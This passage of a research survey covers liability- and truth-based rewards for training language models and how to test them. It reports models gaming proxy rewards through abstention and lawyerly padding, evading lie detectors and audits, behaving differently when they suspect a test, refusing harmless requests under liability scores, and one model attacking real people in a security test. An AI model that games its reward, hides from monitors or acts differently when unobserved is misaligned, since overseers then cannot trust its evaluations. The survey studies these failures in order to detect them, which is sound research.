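Negligence and strict liability both make the warning worthwhile. But under negligence, a careful seller owes nothing for the remaining $2 of harm, so a score based on that rule would be the same whether the advertisement reached a hundred readers or five million. A score based on strict liability would grow with the audience.

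An injured reader must also prove causation under either rule. She would have to show that she saw the advertisement, that she would have continued her treatment without it, and that her illness would not have worsened anyway. The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable. If a chatbot wrote the advertisement, the seller and the chatbot's developer may each blame the other.

### Why expected liability can fall short of the harm

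Because of these difficulties, many injured people never sue, and some who do sue lose. If only 5% of the injuries lead to a successful claim, expected liability without the warning is

0.001 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $0.50,

while the expected harm is still $10. The warning now saves the seller at most 50 cents and costs him $4. A model trained to maximise the seller's profit minus his liability would leave it out, although it prevents $8 of harm.

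The shortfall also varies by type of harm. A large injury with an obvious cause is far more likely to end up in court than a small loss spread over many people. Nobody will sue over the ten minutes an official spends on an unfounded complaint written by a chatbot, so a million such complaints would add nothing to the score. A model could also improve its score equally by halving the number of injuries or by halving the share that lead to claims.

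The standard reply from economists who study law is to scale up the damages. If one injury in 20 leads to a successful claim, the court multiplies the award by 20, so a successful claimant gets $200,000 and expected liability is again $10. This is simpler in training, because no money changes hands and a developer can leave the chance of a claim out of the calculation. The result, however, is a harm-severity reward measured in dollars. The dollar values of injuries still come from law, but the score no longer predicts what anyone will pay.

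The multiplier also has to match the share of injuries that lead to successful claims. If that share is actually 10%, multiplying damages by 20 gives an expected liability of $20 for a $10 harm. The share is hard to estimate because unreported injuries are hard to count, and the right multiplier for a misleading health claim may be wrong for a libel.

Another reply is to use liability as only one part of the score. Kolt and colleagues could accept the shortfall because they expect other methods to deal with harms that the law misses. A developer could also penalise any answer that would be unlawful if a person gave it, without predicting whether anyone would sue. This would penalise the false promise of a cure, but it would treat a harmless breach the same as a fatal one.

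Like a harm score, a liability score can make a model too cautious. Suppose a user asks whether she can safely take two common painkillers together. A good answer is worth $5 to her and carries an expected liability of 50 cents. A refusal seldom gives anyone grounds to sue, so a model trained only on liability would refuse. If the score also includes the $5 benefit, answering has a net value of $4.50 and the model answers. Multiplying the damages by 20 raises the expected liability to $10, which exceeds the benefit, so the model refuses again. Refusing is the right decision only if the expected harm is more than $5, which is true only if fewer than one in ten such injuries lead to a successful claim.

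### Whether models judge carelessness as people do

A training run needs scores for many thousands of answers, far more than lawyers could assess, so a language model would have to predict what a court would decide. Arbel (2025) tested part of this ability in *The Generative Reasonable Person* by repeating a study of negligence by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger.

Jaeger showed people four accident scenarios and asked whether the person who caused the accident had been negligent and how sure they were of their answer. He varied whether 90% or 10% of people took the precaution that would have prevented the accident, and whether that precaution was cheap or expensive. He combined the answers into a 21-point negligence score.

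Arbel gave the scenarios to seven language models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. In half of the trials, the model played one of 99 invented people, each with an age, income, religion and political outlook. Arbel ran each scenario in a new session, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The trials produced 5,529 usable responses. The table shows how many points each change added to the negligence score.

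| Change in the scenario | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, instead of 10% | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| The precaution is cheap instead of expensive | 1.1 | 4.41 |

People and models both gave more weight to custom than to cost, and the effect of cost on people was too small to be statistically significant. All seven models except Gemini 2.5 Pro showed this order. Legal textbooks treat custom as evidence of what is reasonable but give more weight to the cost of the precaution. The models therefore did not simply repeat the textbooks, although Arbel thinks legal texts may explain why cost affected the models more than it affected people.

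Whether this counts as success depends on what the score is for. Jurors decide many negligence cases, so a developer who wants to predict liability should want a model that judges as they do. But suppose 90% of supplement sellers leave out the warning about treatment. Jurors would then be more lenient toward a seller who also left it out, though his readers would be no safer. Training a model on a liability score that correctly predicted this leniency would teach it to copy the industry's careless habits.

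Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. In the negligence study, they roughly doubled the effect of custom and quadrupled the effect of cost. Such errors may not matter when a model only has to rank two answers, but they do when the score has to be weighed against usefulness, because an estimate of $2 and one of $8 can lead to opposite decisions.

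Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, covered more areas of law with shorter questions. They asked 500 people and 26 models for numbers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave a reasonable number and the rest an ideal one. Each model gave reasonable numbers, answering every question 20 times.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgment. On most questions the typical answers from models and humans were fairly close, although the overall spread of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25. The table shows the median answers to some of the questions with larger gaps.

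| What is reasonable? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

The researchers say that no typical model answer is "wildly divergent" from the human one, but this understates the gap where one is nine times the other. They see signs that the models favour governments and companies, but they did not design the questions to test for this, and other questions gave no clear pattern. If this bias is real, it would be a serious flaw in a liability score, since companies are often the defendants. A judge model that rates 5% of profits as enough for safety might score a carmaker as careful when many jurors would find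 it careless. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants.

The models also agreed with one another too much. Nearly all of their answers gave the landlord's notice as 24 hours, while people's answers varied. Disagreement matters in a liability score because a developer can't know which jury will hear a case. If 40% of juries would find a seller negligent and the damages would be $10,000, the seller's expected liability is $4,000. A judge model that always gives the majority's verdict would put it at zero. A developer could instead ask the model to estimate the share of juries that would find negligence, but neither study tested this.

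Both studies compared models' answers with survey responses, not with real verdicts. They also left out the other parts of the calculation, namely whether the injured person would sue, whether she could prove causation and how much she would receive. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### A reasonable-person question in training

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, used a legal standard in training, though without estimating damages. He wanted to stop a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task from also behaving badly in unrelated conversations. He trained Qwen3-4B to write code that cheats, while a frozen copy checked the model's answers against a guiding question. When the copy flagged an answer as unethical, the method generated a better one and used the two as a pair for DPO. The total loss was the ordinary training loss plus 0.1 times the DPO loss.

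In the main version, the question was whether an answer complied with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Kolář also tried Asimov's later set of four laws, a question based on the teachings of Jesus, and the reasonable-person standard. Under that standard, the copy had to decide whether an answer showed ordinary prudence, followed the law, avoided negligence and considered the safety of others.

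A larger model, Qwen3-30B, graded the trained model's answers to 24 harmless questions. In the main comparison, the average alignment score was 91 out of 100 with Kolář's method, 87 with a version of Constitutional AI, and 85 with no protection. Kolář calls the effect of changing the guiding question negligible.

The legal wording therefore added nothing that this test could detect. The model may already have learned a general concept of a bad answer, which any of the four questions would elicit. The test was also not very sensitive, because it did not focus on cases where legal and ethical judgments differ, such as a lawful but cruel reply. Kolář's comparison did not include RLHF either.

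### Who is liable for a chatbot's answer

Courts have not settled when a company is responsible for what its chatbot writes, so even a perfect model of jurors could not yet produce a reliable liability score. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) examined this question under US law for defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death. They had an example from ChatGPT, which had falsely stated that Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets.

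One obstacle to such claims is Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Whether it also protects a company whose model composes new text depends on the system, and courts might treat a chatbot that only quotes existing pages differently from one that writes its own sentences. Some claims also depend on what the speaker knew or intended, which is hard to establish when a model produced the words. Henderson and colleagues oppose broad immunity for AI companies but also warn against broad liability. They want courts to consider how each system works, so that companies have a reason to invest in safety.

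Companies have lost some cases, including one Rane describes in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for false information its chatbot had given to customers. The deciding factor was that a customer could reasonably believe the chatbot. Because the dispute was between a business and its own customers, the ruling doesn't settle what a company owes to a stranger who reads something its chatbot wrote.

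On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states brought much larger cases against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and that their complaints share long passages of text. The suits allege violations of state consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

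The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Florida had already sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, and the company also faces dozens of private suits.

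These are allegations, and the cases may end without a ruling on them. Meta settled similar claims over social media in August 2026, and a settlement creates no precedent. Consumer protection suits are also hard to use for scoring single answers. They often concern a company's overall conduct, such as how it designs a product and what it tells the public about the product's safety, so a developer would have to decide how to divide a penalty among millions of conversations.

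Unsettled law also changes the expected liability. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that courts will hold developers liable at all for advertisements like the one for the supplement. A developer that would otherwise bear the whole 50 cents then has an expected liability of about 17 cents per copy, although the expected harm is still $10. A single ruling could bring the liability down to zero or back up to 50 cents, but a model trained on the old figure would keep behaving the same way until someone retrained it.

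## Tests of whether models exploit the new scores

Models can still hack the reward when a score for truth, harm or liability replaces human ratings, because each of these scores is a proxy. Each one overrates some answers, and training makes those answers more common.

Scoring errors that are very rare before training can become common after it. Suppose a judge model estimates the liability for advertisements, and the line "approved by our lawyers" adds two points to an advertisement's score whatever else it claims. If only 0.1% of the reference model's drafts contain the line, the judge will be almost always right in a test on those drafts. But if training reaches its exact optimum, the line appears in 0.7% of drafts at β = 1 and in 75% at β = 0.25.

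A judge's accuracy before training is weak evidence of its accuracy afterwards. Researchers can test for exploitation by checking whether the improvement persists when they train for longer, grade with a different judge, ask other types of question, or put the model under pressure from users or attackers.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on a legal score designed to be easy to exploit. The score was a weighted sum of the counts of citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and words (0.3), after the counts were put on a common scale. Correctness did not affect the score. They used GRPO to train the model on 476 yes/no questions from LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning, and tested it on 320 others. The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

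| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses that gave a final answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of responses with a final answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The average reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7 during training. Accuracy fell on all 16 question types and reached zero on nine.

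Missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy. The model answered only 10.9% of the questions and got 65.7% of those right, which gives an overall accuracy of 7.2%. Accuracy among the questions it answered rose, but this is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability, because there were only about 35 such answers. On a smaller test set, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20%, or one correct answer out of five.

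Sahoo and Shenk call this behaviour strategic abstention. They argue that never answering is an optimal response to any reward based on surface features, unless the reward penalises it. Essays with the same citations, jargon and length score the same whether or not they end with an answer, while a bare "Answer: Yes" scores much lower. But this shows only that the model had no incentive to answer, not that it had an incentive to avoid answering.

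The length limit may explain the rest. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which wouldn't fit. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, so the limit could cut off an answer given on the last line. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model learned not to commit to an answer or reached the limit before giving one. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle this. They also used only one model and one random seed.

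They suggest asking for the answer first, capping the length reward below the limit and adding a reward for correctness. The correctness reward would have to be more than two points for a short correct answer to match the average response late in training, which scored about 1.0, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1.

The paper also proposes ways to detect such a failure, with mixed success. The Confidence Theater Score measures how lawyerly a response looks. It depends almost entirely on length, which the reward also favoured, so after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum and the score could not distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. The Citation Plausibility Rate checks whether citations have a believable form. All 12 case names extracted from 84 responses passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. For a bare case name, the check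 requires only that each party's name have at least three characters, so it can't replace looking the case up.

The Regret Gap is more promising because it uses correct answers. It takes the rise in the training reward and subtracts the rise in correctness, rescaled to the same units:

Regret Gap = (rise in reward) − α · (rise in correctness).

The gap should stay near zero while the improvement is real, and it ended at about 1.1. However, the researchers set α from the first tenth of training, assuming that reward and correctness rise together at that stage, and accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3% between steps 15 and 45 of 476 while the reward rose. This makes the gap's size hard to interpret, though its direction is still informative. The measure is most useful when only a small sample of questions has an answer key, because a developer with correct answers for every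 training question could reward correctness directly.

Nobody proposes counting legal terms as a measure of liability, so the experiment doesn't show that a serious legal score would fail in the same way. A judge model might still rate answers too highly for sounding lawyerly, and a developer who looked only at the rising reward would not notice.

### A detailed rubric and a second judge

A better legal score gave better results in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to turn 24,406 Korean court judgments into trees of legal issues. In one case, an insurer had to pay for a death only if the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depended on the cause of death, such as choking or an existing illness.

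The model in training reads the facts and predicts the court's order. It earns 5 points for the right order, up to 2 for mentioning the issues the court considered, and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them. In a case with five issues, each mention is worth 0.4 points and each correct conclusion another 0.6.

Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with GRPO, using Gemma-3-27B as the judge. They then graded the results with a different judge, Gemini-2.0-Flash.

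| Model | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 4.02 |
| Gemma-3-4B, rewarded for the final order only | 4.31 |
| Gemma-3-4B, rewarded with the full rubric | 4.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B, untrained | 4.82 |

The model trained on the rubric did well on it, as expected. It also predicted the court's order correctly more often than the model rewarded only for correct predictions.

The gain survived a change of judge, so it can't come only from quirks of Gemma-3-27B. TruthRL passed a similar test. Both legal judges used the same rubrics, though, and may have made the same mistakes. When Gemini disagreed with licensed lawyers, it was usually too lenient, accepting concepts that were similar but legally different. If Gemma-3-27B is lenient in the same way, a model could exploit that and still score well with both judges. The lawyers graded answers from other models, so their grades don't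 show whether the trained model did this.

Training also led the model to mention fewer of the relevant issues. The rubric never deducts points for mentioning an issue, even when the conclusion is wrong, so the model gained nothing directly by leaving one out. Lee and colleagues think it dropped the harder issues because a mistake on one of them often leads to the wrong final order, which loses the model five points. They ran each kind of training only once.

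The study provides little evidence about liability for injuries. To keep only cases with a predictable outcome, the researchers removed judgments that mentioned compensation for damages, degrees of negligence, or pain and suffering. A liability score would depend on the kinds of cases they removed.

### Errors that do no damage

Every score makes errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score with the fewest errors can be the wrong choice, because the effect of an error depends on which answers the model already gives.

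They analyse a simple policy that gives each answer a number, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. In the simplest case, training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

An answer therefore becomes more common only if it scores above the current average, and it does so faster if the model already writes it often. Some scoring errors do almost no damage. If a false answer scores −0.8 instead of −1 and the average is −0.5, training still makes it rarer. An error on an answer that the model almost never writes also has little effect at first. The effect is guaranteed to stay small only for a fixed amount of training, and extending that guarantee to longer training requires the answer to be exponentially rarer. A short run could therefore fail to reveal a flaw like the one in the "approved by our lawyers" example.

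Some scoring errors even help. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat, and the model gives one of three answers, whose true scores are 1, 0.8 and −1. The last two columns show the formula's rate, first with the true scores and then with the vague reply wrongly scored −1.

| Answer | True score | Starting share | Rate with true scores | Rate with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear correction | 1 | 1% | +0.016 | +0.020 |
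| Vague reply that every body is different | 0.8 | 20% | +0.284 | −0.004 |
| Agreement | −1 | 79% | −0.300 | −0.016 |

With the true scores, the vague reply becomes the model's usual answer. The average score then approaches 0.8, and the clear correction, now even rarer, scores only 0.2 above it. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay in learning the best answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer is rare enough at the start. With the error, only the correction becomes more common. A model that already gave the correction half the time would not need the error to learn it.

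TruthRL scores "I don't know" below a right answer but above a wrong one. A model that seldom finds the right answer might therefore learn to abstain on questions it could have learned to answer.

The mathematics assumes a single prompt and an exactly calculated average, but Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-1.7B. They used GRPO to train it to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding it only when it followed both taught it both. In other cases, partial credit worked better.

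They also trained four small language models with 13 different reward models. Reward models are usually graded by how often they rank two answers correctly. A revised measure, which ignored errors that were probably harmless to the model in training, usually predicted better which reward model would help most. Even so, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A reward model's leaderboard rank is therefore a poor substitute for a trial run with the model a developer wants to train.

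### Questions about things that don't exist

A score can look good on one type of question and fail on another. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested this with ordinary preference rewards. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models against small reward models from the same two families. They used the average score from two larger reward models as their measure of true quality.

By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in the trusted score. In one run, a test at step 50 would have found little wrong, because this share was only 7%. The trusted score stopped improving at step 370, and by step 600 the share had risen to 39%.

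The researchers then asked about roughly 300 things they had made up, including studies, laws, novels and towns. An honest model would say it couldn't verify them. The researchers also asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Model in training | Reward model | Invented details about made-up things | Gave no answer to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 83% | 10% |
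| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

After training against the Llama reward model, the models mostly stopped answering ordinary questions and instead explained how to look things up. The training looks very successful if they are tested only on the made-up items. An honesty test needs both types of question, because a model could do well on made-up items by never answering and on ordinary questions by always answering, even when it has to guess.

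By contrast, training hardly changed how the models responded to pressure from users. All of them gave more wrong answers when the user suggested one. Both reward models scored answers that followed a wrong suggestion about the same as answers that didn't, so training had no gap to amplify. A reward model that preferred agreement, like those that Shapira and colleagues tested, would probably have made the problem worse.

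Neither this study nor the two legal ones tested the models against attackers, who search for requests that a model handles badly. This test matters most for harm scores. OpenAI's o3 refused the pyrotechnics request but answered a more technical wording of it, and an attacker can try thousands of rewordings.

### Auditing the reward during training

A trusted score may be too slow or expensive to use on every answer. A developer could use a cheap score for most answers and check a random sample with the trusted one. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an answer that escapes the audit receives the cheap score. An audited answer receives

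trusted score − F · max(0, cheap score − trusted score − tolerance),

where F sets the size of the fine for an answer that the cheap score overrated. The tolerance lets ordinary disagreements go unpunished.

Suppose an answer's initial score is 2, its trusted score is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.5. The answer is overrated by 1.5 points, which is one point more than the tolerance allows. With F = 50 and audits of 2% of answers, it receives −49.5 if audited. With F = 5 and audits of 20%, it receives −4.5 if audited. The average fine, counting the times the answer isn't audited, is one point in both cases.

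The researchers compared several such policies on the Qwen model, using the Qwen reward model. Two other language models judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model.

| Share of answers audited | F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| All (trusted score only) | – | 75.7% |

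Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones, even though the average fine was the same. The win rate rose by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5) for every tenfold increase in the number of audits. One likely reason is that rare fines give an erratic signal. The model learned from eight answers to each prompt. When 2% of answers are audited, there is only a 15% chance that any of the eight is checked with the trusted score. When 20% are audited, the chance is 83%.

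The third row shows that the fine itself mattered. Auditing 5% of answers without a fine raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and adding the fine raised it by another 2.9.

The researchers also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever its usual score exceeded that of a second reward model by a fixed amount. The win rate was 73.1%, but the audit rate rose from the planned 5% to 8.2% as the model changed. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, which may mean that the model was learning to avoid audits, though the difference from random audits was not statistically significant. Penalizing length and using the lower of two reward models' scores took fewer resources but did worse than no audits, with win rates of 60.4% and 61.4%.

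The study's trusted score was a preference reward, so the study doesn't show that audits would make a truth or harm score reliable. The design could be applied to truthfulness by having people check the facts in a random 5% of the answers that an automatic checker has graded.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with a lie detector could produce either honest models or models that evade the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy and the strength of the KL penalty.

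### Models that suspect a test

All of these checks assume that a model behaves in a test as it does with real users. Monitoring a released model could reveal a difference, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

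A model that suspects it is being tested sometimes behaves differently as a result. In its own tests, Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

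Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 10% of the rest. If it classifies 90% of test conversations as tests, the measured rate of harmful answers is 1.9%. If it classifies only 10% of real conversations as tests, the rate in real use is 9.1%, almost five times as high. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety scores can become optimistic upper bounds for this reason.

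A model's suspicion that it is being tested probably affects honesty tests less when they have an answer key, because a suspicious model still can't give a birthday it never learned. It could still say "I don't know" more readily, or admit a mistake that it would hide from a user. A comparison of two training methods could also be misleading if one of them makes models more suspicious, since those models might behave more safely only in the test.

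Checking whether a model mentions being tested is not enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often said it suspected a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that different kinds of suspicion affect behaviour differently, so a single rate of suspicion can mislead.

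A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a good result more than a bad one. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

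### Telling a robust score from a hacked one

Suppose a developer trains a model on an automatic fact-checker's score, and the share of claims the checker marks as false falls from 20% to 10%. The table shows what to expect next if the improvement is real, and what would suggest that the model has exploited the checker.

| What the developer changes | Robust score | Hacked score |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | Human fact-checkers also find fewer false claims, and the rate stays low as training continues. | The score keeps rising, but the human fact-checkers' results stall or get worse. |
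| Judge | Other judges and human experts find a fall of similar size. | The fall shrinks or disappears. |
| Type of question | The model invents less and still answers ordinary questions in useful detail. | The model deflects, or writes vague statements that are easy to support. |
| Pressure | The rate stays low when users insist on a false belief or attackers reword their requests. | False claims return. |
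| Signs of a test | The rate is similar in realistic conversations without such signs. | The rate is low only when the model suspects a test. |

The developer should investigate a single bad result before discarding the score, since the second judge may be the one that is wrong. Passing most of these tests is not conclusive either, because judges that rely on the same mistaken web pages will agree with one another. Response length and the share of unanswered questions are easy to track and can give an early warning of exploitation, as they would have with the lawyerly Qwen model.

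## Benchmarks and the design of a fair comparison

Most experiments on truth, harm and hindsight scores either left out RLHF or compared the new score with a weak version of RLHF. A fairer comparison needs a strong RLHF model and tests that don't favour either method. Public benchmarks provide some of those tests, but their scoring rules often favour one kind of training over another.

### Factual accuracy

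Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used an automated agent to write 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model has no search engine, and the prompt tells it that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. A judge model marks each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

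100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67, although the new version dropped the easiest questions.

Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate is 12/21, or about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third lowest, at 8%. A model that knows little can still get a low rate if it seldom answers.

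SimpleQA Verified also asks short factual questions. Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of them correctly in April 2026, compared with about 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

Older tests are less useful for the strongest models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe NaturalQuestions (2019), one of the sets used to test TruthRL, as saturated. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA (2021) as evidence that models repeat common human misconceptions, but TruthfulQA has been public for so long that its answers have probably leaked into training data. Such tests can still be hard for small models, as TruthRL's results on NaturalQuestions show.

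Leaked questions matter less in a trial where every model has the same starting point, because all of them have seen the same text. But a memorised answer doesn't show what a model does when it is unsure, which is the behaviour a truthfulness reward should change. One way to check for leaks is to compare scores on public and private questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released the new version of AA-Omniscience in October, 86 models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there was no sign of widespread leakage.

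AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and covers questions that a model should decline or query, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. As *TIAR* (2026) explains, the benchmark's main score balances the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines against the share of its abstentions that were justified.

### Honesty under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. In each example, the model first responds under pressure to lie, then answers three times about the same claim without pressure. A judge model identifies the position each response takes, and a program compares the positions. A model that believes muscle can turn into fat, and says so under pressure, is honest but inaccurate.

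The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure, such as asking the model for made-up statistics, asking it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and giving it private facts while instructing it to tell the user something else.

Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% for honesty. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a lower honesty rate than for other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed system prompts that asked for conspiracy theories, such as that the moon landing was faked. It identified the claims as false but classed the requests as "low-harm". Whether this counts as lying depends partly on who will read the text and what they will take it to be, as with the supplement advertisement.

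Anthropic's honesty rate counts every response that doesn't contradict the model's belief, so a model could raise its score by evading the question. A trial should therefore report evasive answers separately.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy has no single standard test. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counted how many considerations a model offered for and against the choice a person was already leaning towards. All 102 models surveyed, from 17 companies, offered more considerations for that choice than against it, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. This measure doesn't separate flattery from good advice, because some people are leaning towards the right choice.

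Questions with an answer key avoid that problem, but a small model may change its answer when a user objects simply because its answers are erratic. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) therefore adjusts its sycophancy scores for erratic changes on multiple-choice medical questions. The adjustment lowered the scores, especially for models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

A model that never changes its answer would do very well on a sycophancy test in which the user is always wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can make a model worse at responding to good reasons. The test should therefore include users who are right, and count it as an error when the model rejects their corrections.

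A model's tone can also get worse as it agrees with users less. Anthropic used two other models to conduct about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1 and found it less sycophantic than earlier models but more dismissive or moralising than Mythos 5.

### Harmful output

Tests of harmful output need both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Scores on XSTest, which supplies the harmless kind, were already close to the maximum in OpenAI's 2024 experiment with rules. OpenSafeIntent is much harder, with a best score of 0.56 out of 1.

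The newest results come mostly from companies' own tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances, and rarely refused needlessly. Since the companies use different requests and policies, these results can't show which company's model is safer.

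### When the test repeats the reward

AA-Omniscience uses the same scoring rule as TruthRL's reward, except for partial answers. A model trained with TruthRL would therefore have an advantage on AA-Omniscience even if it had no more knowledge than the other models tested.

Suppose two models each have a 90% chance of being right on the same 40 of 100 questions and a 30% chance on the other 60. Model A was trained to answer only when its confidence is above 50%, so it gets 36 right and 4 wrong and skips the other 60. Model B was trained to answer when its confidence is above 20%, so it answers all 100 and gets 54 right and 46 wrong.

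| Points lost for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 54 |
| 0.25 (the penalty that suits a 20% threshold) | 35 | 42.5 |
| 1 (the AA-Omniscience rule) | 32 | 8 |

Each model scores higher under the rule that matches its training. A fairer test would have both models state their confidence, then drop B's least confident answers until B has answered as many questions as A. With 40 answers each, the models tie.

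Preference training has the same kind of advantage on AlpacaEval's estimates of human preference. The problem also arises when training and testing share prompts or judges. Anthropic says its alignment tests don't share prompts, tools or detailed scenarios with training, except where marked. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training.

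### Choosing the preference reward

A strong RLHF model needs a good reward model, and leaderboard scores alone are not enough to identify one. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared 24 models' scores on RewardBench, the standard test of reward models, with their results on social questions. Models with higher scores tended to be better at recognising safe and moral answers (rank correlation 0.80) and at avoiding racial (0.56) and religious (0.52) stereotypes. But for gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, which was not quite statistically significant, and for the size of gender bias on a separate test it was −0.09.

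Averages can hide these differences. Skywork-8B, a leading reward model, scored pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations of a text. It scored the stereotype higher in about 51% of all pairs, which looks almost neutral, but in 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about occupations. It scored the anti-stereotype higher in 57% of the pairs about race and 60% of those about religion.

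Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a model to make less relevant choices. InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. But it mostly chose the relevant sentence when given a more explicit instruction, so the result depends on the wording of the test.

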